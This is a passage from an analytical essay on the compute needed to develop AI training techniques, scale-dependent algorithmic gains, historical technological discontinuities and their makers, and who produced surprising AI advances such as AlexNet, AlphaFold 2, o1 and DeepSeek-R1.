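| PTD-P | Splits training across a very large cluster | 2021 | Negligible | 479,232 | Company |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | University |
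| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown | Company |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown | Company |

About half of the 36 techniques took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Limiting researchers to 8 H100 chips would also have ruled out only about half of them.

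These results make small teams look more capable than they probably are. In Barnett's table, 21 techniques used 2 × 10^21 FLOP or less, but nine of them used almost none. Most of the nine are more efficient ways to do the same calculation, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Testing them can still take a large cluster, though. At least five of the nine used more hardware than 8 H100s, and PTD-P used the equivalent of nearly 480.

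The hardware result is also incomplete, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 techniques. The missing figures are mostly for techniques that used a lot of compute, including 12 of the 15 that used more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Only 13 of the 36 techniques can be shown to fit within both limits. Longer runs can partly make up for having less hardware, since 8 H100s at full speed could perform all the operations behind the Chinchilla scaling laws in about 150 days.

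The techniques date from 2014 to 2024, and the later ones took far more compute to develop. Excluding techniques that used negligible FLOP, compute per technique grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing a technique roughly doubled annually. All eight techniques from 2024 used more than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10^22. If the trends continue to 2028, the median technique will need 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much compute as GPT-3 used.

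Some of this growth may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. Five of the eight techniques from 2024 came from DeepSeek, and a lab with a big cluster has little reason to test its ideas on a small one. Barnett expects researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

Several omissions work in the other direction. Besides failed experiments, the totals leave out later tests of whether a technique still works in bigger models, and the earlier research it builds on. The models are open, so techniques that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret don't appear, and neither do post-training techniques, which developers apply after the main training run.

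Compute doesn't explain who developed the techniques. Companies developed 29 of the 36, and universities developed seven. Even among the 21 techniques that used the least FLOP, companies developed 15. The companies' share may partly reflect a habit of citing one's own colleagues, since DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 techniques on its list. "Company" also covers firms of every size. Still, many of the techniques that needed little compute came from people with access to expensive hardware. For example, Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight authors, was working at Google when he wrote the SwiGLU paper alone. SwiGLU is a small change to the Transformer, and the work used about 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

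### Measuring what a technique is worth

Barnett's list gives every technique the same weight, whether it cut the compute needed for training tenfold or by 5%. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much these savings differ in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper except where noted.

Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C_new, then the gain is:

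f(C) = C / C_new

A gain of 2 means the new method achieves the same result with half the compute. Earlier researchers usually treated the gain as a single number for each technique. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of scale, because a method that saves half the compute in a small model might save nine tenths in a large one. A method whose gain changes with scale is a scale-dependent innovation.

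The researchers began with ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. In each test, they replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Without SwiGLU, it needed 1.17 times as much compute. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of representing word order, 1.67 for a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and 1.87 for moving a normalisation step. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

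Multiplying the gains from individual changes overstates their combined effect. For the four changes that separate an early Transformer from a modern one, multiplication gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. Older components seem to work better with one another than with newer ones. The modern Transformer's total advantage over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the main type of recurrent network before 2017, was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 that multiplication gives.

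These gains are puzzlingly small compared with those in an earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used hundreds of published language models to estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The ablations account for less than a factor of ten. Adding rough estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text and a design called mixture of experts brings the total to a factor of about 76.

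### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss closely followed a power law for each design:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

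The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute rises, with power-law exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 respectively. To reach the same loss, the Transformer needs compute that grows only as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067 / 0.093, or 0.72. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute (10^0.28 ≈ 1.9).

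Over roughly the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the advantage rose from 7.9 to 29. By extrapolation, it was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. An early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and the researchers concluded that the later refinements give about the same gain at every scale. (Even a gap of 0.004 would increase the gain by about 80% over six powers of ten, so this conclusion is safer for small models than for large ones.)

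Gundlach and colleagues found one other large, scale-dependent change, in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in compute. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after a model they trained with it.

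Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching rules. It gives about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 11x at the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. The old rule therefore wasted little compute in small models but a great deal in large ones.

For 2023 they take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as typical of notable models and multiply the gains:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

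On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total, or about 3.1 of the 3.5 powers of ten by which required compute fell. The total still falls short of Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small untested techniques might explain the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, trained with ever more compute, becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary Transformers. A single idea from 2017, the Transformer, can therefore look like years of steady invention because developers keep applying it with more compute.

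### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the first version of the paper extrapolated such results across five orders of magnitude. Gains might depend on scale at some scales but not at others.

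Small errors grow a lot over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the predictions fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had data. Their totals for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper gave 6,930 for the same period, and the revision halved that estimate. The share from the two scale-dependent changes varies much less and is a majority in all these tests.

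Tuning is a more serious worry, because poor tuning can make an optimiser's advantage seem to depend on model size when it doesn't. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimisers and finds that the advantage of the best newer ones over AdamW, the usual choice, shrinks to a factor of 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion parameters. But in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), three newer optimisers keep an advantage of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjust the training settings correctly as the model grows. With a less suitable adjustment, one optimiser's advantage falls below 1.1 in the largest model.

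The same thing could have happened to the LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They did tune learning rates the same way for each design, and they cite Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech models, which also found steeper improvement for Transformers. So the direction of the effect is reasonably believable, but the factor of 352 is little more than a guess.

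Gundlach and colleagues probably understate the importance of scale by assuming that mixture-of-experts models bring a constant gain of 2. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have far more parameters without needing more computation per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and found that the gain grew with compute, passing 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a design that used about 3% of its experts at a time.

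They then tested the prediction. A mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token matched an ordinary model of 6.1 billion parameters after training on the same trillion tokens. It needed about one-seventh as many operations, and the test was at a scale far closer to real use than 29 million parameters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites this result in arguing that scale dependence matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. However, all 17.5 billion parameters still take up memory, which can be a problem for a team with few chips.

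### What a small team can see

The Transformer took far less compute to develop than the Chinchilla rule. It needed only one machine, and its advantage was large even in tiny models. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, over 2,600 times as much as the Transformer. The machine Google used for the Transformer would have taken about 39 years to run them at full speed.

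A small team working at 10^20 FLOP would also have had trouble noticing that the old rule was wrong, because a gain of 1.2 is easy to mistake for slightly better tuning. Researchers at OpenAI, a large lab, got the rule wrong partly because they had drawn it from small models. But later researchers also traced the mistake to leaving some parameters out of the count and to an unsuitable setting at the start of training. Fixing those two problems doesn't take a big cluster, so a careful small team might have found at least part of the correction.

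Sometimes a small team has the right idea, but its models are too small to show the benefit. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory that a Transformer uses while generating text. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, early tests mostly used small models in which memory was not a major concern, so the benefit was not obvious. The technique became important as models grew. Barnett's inventory lists a later generalisation, grouped-query attention, among the techniques from Llama 3.

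Small experiments can also overstate a technique's value. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering training data may be one. Patel and Han suspect that their small models gained so much from better data because those models had little capacity to waste, and that a large model could learn from nearly everything. They also think newer network designs help mainly by letting developers train much larger models without the process breaking down, a benefit that a test at 10^19 FLOP can hardly measure.

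A small team that can't test its ideas in a large model may drop one that would have worked there, or publish one that won't. A large lab can test such ideas at several model sizes and plot the trend. It doesn't have to run every test at full scale, but it needs a wide enough range of sizes to tell a change in slope from noise.

Better chips let small teams test ideas at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues treat 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023, and eight H100s at full speed could perform that much computation in about 19 days. With today's chips, a small team could probably have discovered the Chinchilla rule, but it would have more difficulty discovering an idea whose benefits appear only at 10^25 FLOP.

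### The same problem in post-training

Nobody appears to have published an inventory like Barnett's for post-training, although much of the recent progress comes from it. Epoch AI lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for single post-training techniques, and about 10 times for early reasoning models on some benchmarks. These estimates are rough, and none shows how the gain changes with compute.

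The nearest thing to a scaling experiment is from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Working mostly at Meta, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The share of problems that a model solves rises with compute C and then levels off, and they describe it with this curve:

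score = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R_0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

A short test can lead researchers to pick the wrong method, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both methods start at 0.20 and have B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow method has a ceiling of 0.65 and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

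| GPU-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

A team that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the method that improved faster and never learn that its performance had a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. They also found that many popular adjustments mainly changed how fast a model improved, while a few raised the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

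Their results are partly encouraging for small teams. They fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a stable run and forecast the next 8,000 quite well. The best recipe also combined existing methods, so its value came from testing rather than invention. But the curves only became reliable after about 1,500 GPU-hours. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four chips, on which 1,500 GPU-hours takes 16 days and 8,000 takes 83. A small team could test one promising idea this way, but not dozens. The experiments used recent GB200 chips, and older ones would take longer.

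Reinforcement learning may also need a fairly capable model to start from, because a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought considers it likely that such methods depend strongly on scale, but calls the matter "deeply uncertain" because no one has measured how their gains change with compute. If they do depend strongly on scale, a student in 2019 could have invented the training method behind reasoning models, tried it on a model like GPT-2 and reasonably concluded that it was useless.

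### Who gets the benefit

If the gains from a new technique grow with compute, a published idea is worth more to a frontier lab than to the small team that invented it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms made training only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32 times they attribute to better hardware. Using the first version of their paper, Forethought calculates a gain of 155 times for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, and 21,400 times for one whose compute grew along with that of leading models.

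*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of finished models, seems at first to show the opposite. It analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. (Thompson also worked on Gundlach and colleagues' study.) It attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Better techniques mattered most for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

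The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mertens and colleagues' statistical model assumes that a better technique multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, the model will count that growth as an effect of compute rather than of the Transformer. A frontier lab could therefore get most of its lead from a technique whose advantage grows with scale and still appear in these results to have succeeded by spending more.

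Some of the efficiency of small models may also come from distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. Mertens and colleagues mention teacher models as one possible source of a company's advantage, but their compute estimates cover only the student. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, but required BERT to be trained first.

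Small teams benefit from new techniques because abilities that once needed a large cluster become affordable a few years later. They benefit less at the frontier, where a jump would occur, because the lab with the most compute gets the largest improvement from a published technique.

Scale-dependent gains also mean that an idea can cause a larger sudden jump if it is discovered later. Forethought notes that an idea giving a factor of 3 today might give a factor of 100 if nobody found it until models were much larger. If researchers had discovered the Transformer only in 2023, the first lab to adopt it would have gained a factor of 352 at once, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. If algorithms otherwise improved threefold a year, this would equal a little over five years of progress, about half of what AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

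But without the Transformer, the trend would have been much slower. The other gains in Gundlach and colleagues' total multiply to a factor of only about 9.6 over 11 years, or 23% a year. At that rate, a factor of 352 equals about 28 years of algorithmic progress, well into AI Impacts' moderate range. This estimate ignores the extra compute that would have kept LSTMs improving, and it relies on a very uncertain extrapolation. Still, a sudden jump could happen if compute kept growing while everyone overlooked a better method, and then somebody tried it on a large cluster.

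## Sudden jumps in the history of technology and who made them

Other technologies have made sudden jumps equal to several decades or more of progress at their earlier pace. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and the price of books. It last updated the results substantially in April 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier path. On average, jumps of this kind supplied about 14% of the progress in a trend.

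Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, clear jump. The average trend had 0.001 of them a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps and then chose trends that looked likely to contain them. It therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound. But the average includes long early periods with very little data, and nine of the ten events behind these jumps happened after 1800.

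Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common. When AI Impacts described the base rate for all technologies as extremely low, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years.

The George Washington Bridge in New York, which Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, uses as an example, shows the method at work. Between 1826 and 1929 the record span grew from 577 to 1,850 feet, or 12.36 feet a year. The new bridge reached 3,501 feet two years later:

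(3,501 − 1,850) / 12.36 − 2 ≈ 132 years

In other cases, the size of the jump depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts calculates that it was about 400 years early if ship size was growing exponentially. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as the earlier trend, had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

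### Ten jumps and their makers

Grace left open whether jumps come more often from new insights or from further work on known methods, and didn't sort the events by maker. The last two columns of this table are therefore a new classification, not a finding of AI Impacts, and several entries are debatable. "A few people" refers to the staff who took the final step, whatever their budget. "Spending" means the makers mainly put more money, labour or development work into existing technology.

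| Event | What jumped | Years early | Maker | Idea or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | State | Both |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Firm | Spending |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Firm | Spending |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Firm | Spending |
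| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | State | Spending |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | A few people | Spending |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | State | Both |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | State | Both |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | State | Spending |
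| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A few people | Idea |

By this count, states made five of the jumps, firms made three and a few people made two. Six came mainly from spending, three needed both an idea and spending, and only the superconductor came mainly from an idea.

The firms are doubtful cases because each project had one person driving it. As far as Grace can tell, the *Great Eastern* was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be a good ship. The businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable, invested a lot of his own money and formed new companies after failures.

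The first transatlantic cable lasted only six weeks, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. The cable took about 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The second cable came eight years later, mostly because Field couldn't raise the money sooner. Grace suggests that Field may have brought fast communication forward by years but had little effect on the size of either jump.

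If Brunel and Field count as the makers, a few people made five of the ten jumps. If the flight counts as the work of the aircraft industry, the number falls to one.

The bridge is also hard to classify because its builder was a public body, the Port of New York Authority, which adopted a 1924 design by Othmar Ammann, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*. Ammann relied on an unconfirmed theory that a very long deck needs less stiffening in proportion to its length. A typical long span was about 60 times as long as its deck was thick, and Ammann's was about 350 times. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* explains that it tracks span rather than total length because money can add spans to a bridge more easily than it can lengthen each one. So the new theory probably mattered, as did the city's willingness to pay for a very large bridge.

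The Pyramid of Djoser also counts as both, since it was Egypt's first colossal stone structure and took an enormous amount of labour. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, may have needed no new idea. Grace suggests such a gun had been possible for some time but wasn't worth building until Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians.

### Steady progress that crossed a threshold

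John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop transatlantic flight in a modified Vickers Vimy, a First World War bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the record for ocean liners. Aircraft had been improving for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. When one could, the record rose at once to reflect all those years of gains in speed. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners.

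The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight, and several teams were preparing to try for it. If Alcock and Brown had failed, someone else would probably have made nearly the same jump soon afterwards. Christiano expects crowded fields to progress gradually, and this one may well have done so on aviation's own measures.

The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, was a similar case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start very fast to travel far. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires roughly 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft in 1957, so the first missile to cross an ocean had to break the speed record. Grace notes that people who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. Christiano made a similar argument about new AI methods.

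Whether these jumps count as coming from new ideas depends on when we date the ideas. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* describes the flight as a relatively fundamental change in how people crossed the Atlantic. If the aeroplane, the telegraph and the long-range rocket count as the new ideas, then the flight, the first cable and the missile move from "spending" to "both". Six jumps would then have needed both, and only three would have come mainly from spending.

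### The superconductor and the atomic bomb

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is very cold. From 1911 to 1986, researchers gradually raised the highest working temperature from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to less than 30, which was apparently the theoretical limit at the time. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, then tried ceramics instead of the usual metal alloys and reached 35 kelvin. AI Impacts measures this jump as equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace doesn't count it as a clear one because the earlier trend was uneven.

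The following year, small groups at the University of Houston and the University of Alabama in Huntsville reached 93 kelvin with a related ceramic. At the old rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the jump was:

(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Two people at a large company had the unusual idea, and small university groups made the jump. This reverses the usual account, in which small teams supply ideas and large organisations turn them into big results.

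Nuclear weapons also followed a discovery in basic science, but it took a state to build them. Over roughly the thousand years before 1945, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight. The early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, argues that the size of the jump came from the physics of nuclear reactions, not from the money spent. Nuclear reactions release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. On this view, even centuries of low spending would have produced no nuclear weapons and then, suddenly, very powerful ones. A commenter objected that engineers can build nuclear weapons with very low yields. Another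 replied that even small ones release a great deal of energy for their weight, and that energy per unit of weight is what jumped.

The spending still determined who could make the bomb, and when. About 90% of the project's cost went to building factories and producing the nuclear material, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. By contrast, testing a new ceramic takes a furnace and some cooling equipment, so a university group could do it. In AI, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule differed similarly in the resources they required.

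Nuclear weapons were a much smaller advance in cost, if they were one at all. AI Impacts estimates that in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, while another early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for the same explosive power. Including development, the average was about $111,000. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of the weapon. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, as Christiano expects of crowded fields. But it notes that only a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally didn't think it possible. A crowded search for better explosives would not have led to the bomb until physicists changed their minds.

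### How much weight ten cases can bear

The count is weak evidence against the claim that small groups make most large jumps. Even if the ten events were a random sample, two out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for small groups' true share.

The ten cases are also not independent. Four involve speed across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern* laid the second cable. The count leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show which kind of maker was more likely to succeed.

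The choice of trends probably favours rich makers. Sixteen of the 38 measure a feature of a product that is useful but isn't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These had an average of two large jumps each, including unclear ones, compared with 0.3 for the other 22. The six measures of a product's main performance had no large jumps. A government or a firm can sometimes buy a record for size, as Brunel's backers did with a ship that lost money for years, but it is harder to buy one for usefulness.

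The data have errors too. Grace thought further checking might change one or two entries on the list, and would have been surprised by more than three additions or removals. According to a January 2023 note, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) still contained uncorrected errors, but they probably don't affect its finding of no jumps.

Progress after a jump varied widely. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation, but it suggests that a jump often marks the start of faster progress, as it did with superconductors. But the *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship on many measures for about forty years. Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four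 thousand years.

### Chess programs and AlexNet

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. The first is the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the largest jump was four years, in 2008. That year a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the testers also introduced faster computers. Ratings on other lists rose sharply without a change of hardware, so the program probably accounts for part of the jump.

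The Swedish list compares programs on standard computers, which excludes Deep Blue, the special-purpose machine that IBM built to beat the world champion in 1997. A jump that a large company achieved with unusual hardware would therefore not appear in this trend. AI Impacts also hadn't investigated whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system.

The second trend is the error rate in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. In 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other team mislabelled at least 25%. The best error rates had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. If progress was linear, AlexNet's jump was:

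(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this result, as well as four years when using the logarithm of the error rate and six when using its reciprocal. But the contest had run only twice before, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". If the best team in 2010 had scored 26.6% instead of 28.2%, the linear calculation would have given nearly 11 years, enough for a moderate discontinuity.

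## Where surprising AI advances came from

AlexNet had three authors, all at the University of Toronto. Whether surprising advances typically have so few authors depends partly on which advances one counts. A reasonable rule is to count any measured result that beat the earlier trend or experts' stated expectations. This rule excludes ChatGPT, which became famous without setting an important record, and impressive demonstrations that nobody measured.

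DeepSeek-R1 and the Tiny Recursive Model, both in the table below, only partly satisfy the rule. Other systems had already matched or beaten their scores, and the surprise was how little they seemed to cost.

| Case | People credited | Organisation | Compute | Source of the idea | Who scaled it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | University of Toronto | About 5 × 10^17 FLOP, on 2 gaming GPUs | Network design from the 1980s | The same team, then Google and others |
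| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 34 | DeepMind, owned by Google | Under 10^22 FLOP for the final model | Academic biology, plus attention | DeepMind |
| o1, 2024 | Over 100 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Published work on step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Nearly 200 | DeepSeek | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model | o1's example and DeepSeek's own training method | DeepSeek |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 1 | Samsung | A few chips for a few days | An earlier small model from Singapore | Nobody so far |
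| Schema, 2026 | 11 | Impossible Research and two universities | Undisclosed, using large labs' models | The team itself | Large labs, which trained the models |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | OpenAI |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 1 mathematician, with an AI model | Anthropic made the model | Undisclosed | Unclear how person and model shared the work | Anthropic, which trained the model |

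### AlexNet and AlphaFold 2

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Researchers had worked on such networks since the 1980s, and a group in Switzerland had already won smaller contests by training them on GPUs. The 1.2 million labelled training images came from another academic group. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton made real improvements, but a large part of their achievement was training the network at a size that had only just become practical. Two gaming GPUs now sound trivial, but AlexNet was one of the largest convolutional networks of its day, so it is a poor example of success without compute. Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013.

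AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest in which researchers predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

The final model took about 11 days to train on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. Each core could perform about 6 × 10^13 operations per second, so the total was at most:

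128 × 6 × 10^13 × 950,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a fortieth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 earlier that year. A well-funded university could have paid for the final run, though perhaps not for all the experiments before it. Much of the underlying idea came from academia. Biologists had noticed that when two parts of a protein touch, they tend to mutate together, so comparing related proteins gives clues to their shape.

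David Baker's group at the University of Washington heard DeepMind outline its method in December 2020, and by the following July had published a network that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind's advantage therefore probably came more from staffing than from hardware. It had a few dozen people working full time on one problem, whereas an academic lab usually spreads its students over many projects. AlphaFold 2 is evidence that large labs benefit from their staffing, but only weak evidence that they benefit from their compute.

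### Reasoning models and the size of DeepSeek

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which it released in September 2024. On a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% on the first attempt.

Parts of the idea behind o1 had been public for two years. In 2022 Google researchers found that large models answered better when prompted to write out intermediate steps. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google had a model write out solutions to problems, then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. This raised a 6-billion-parameter model's score on school arithmetic problems from about 6% to about 11%. Few people would have predicted o1 from that gain.

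DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for the latest version of o1. OpenAI had already reached this level, so R1 was not a jump in capability, but it did upset expectations about who could build such a model. Many commentators described DeepSeek as a tiny company that had beaten much larger ones on a very small budget.

DeepSeek's technical reports give a different picture. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives:

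6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about ten times the compute behind GPT-3. It used 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and hardware purchases. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 5% more. That last stage cost around $300,000, but this figure excludes the cost of developing V3, which R1 was built on.

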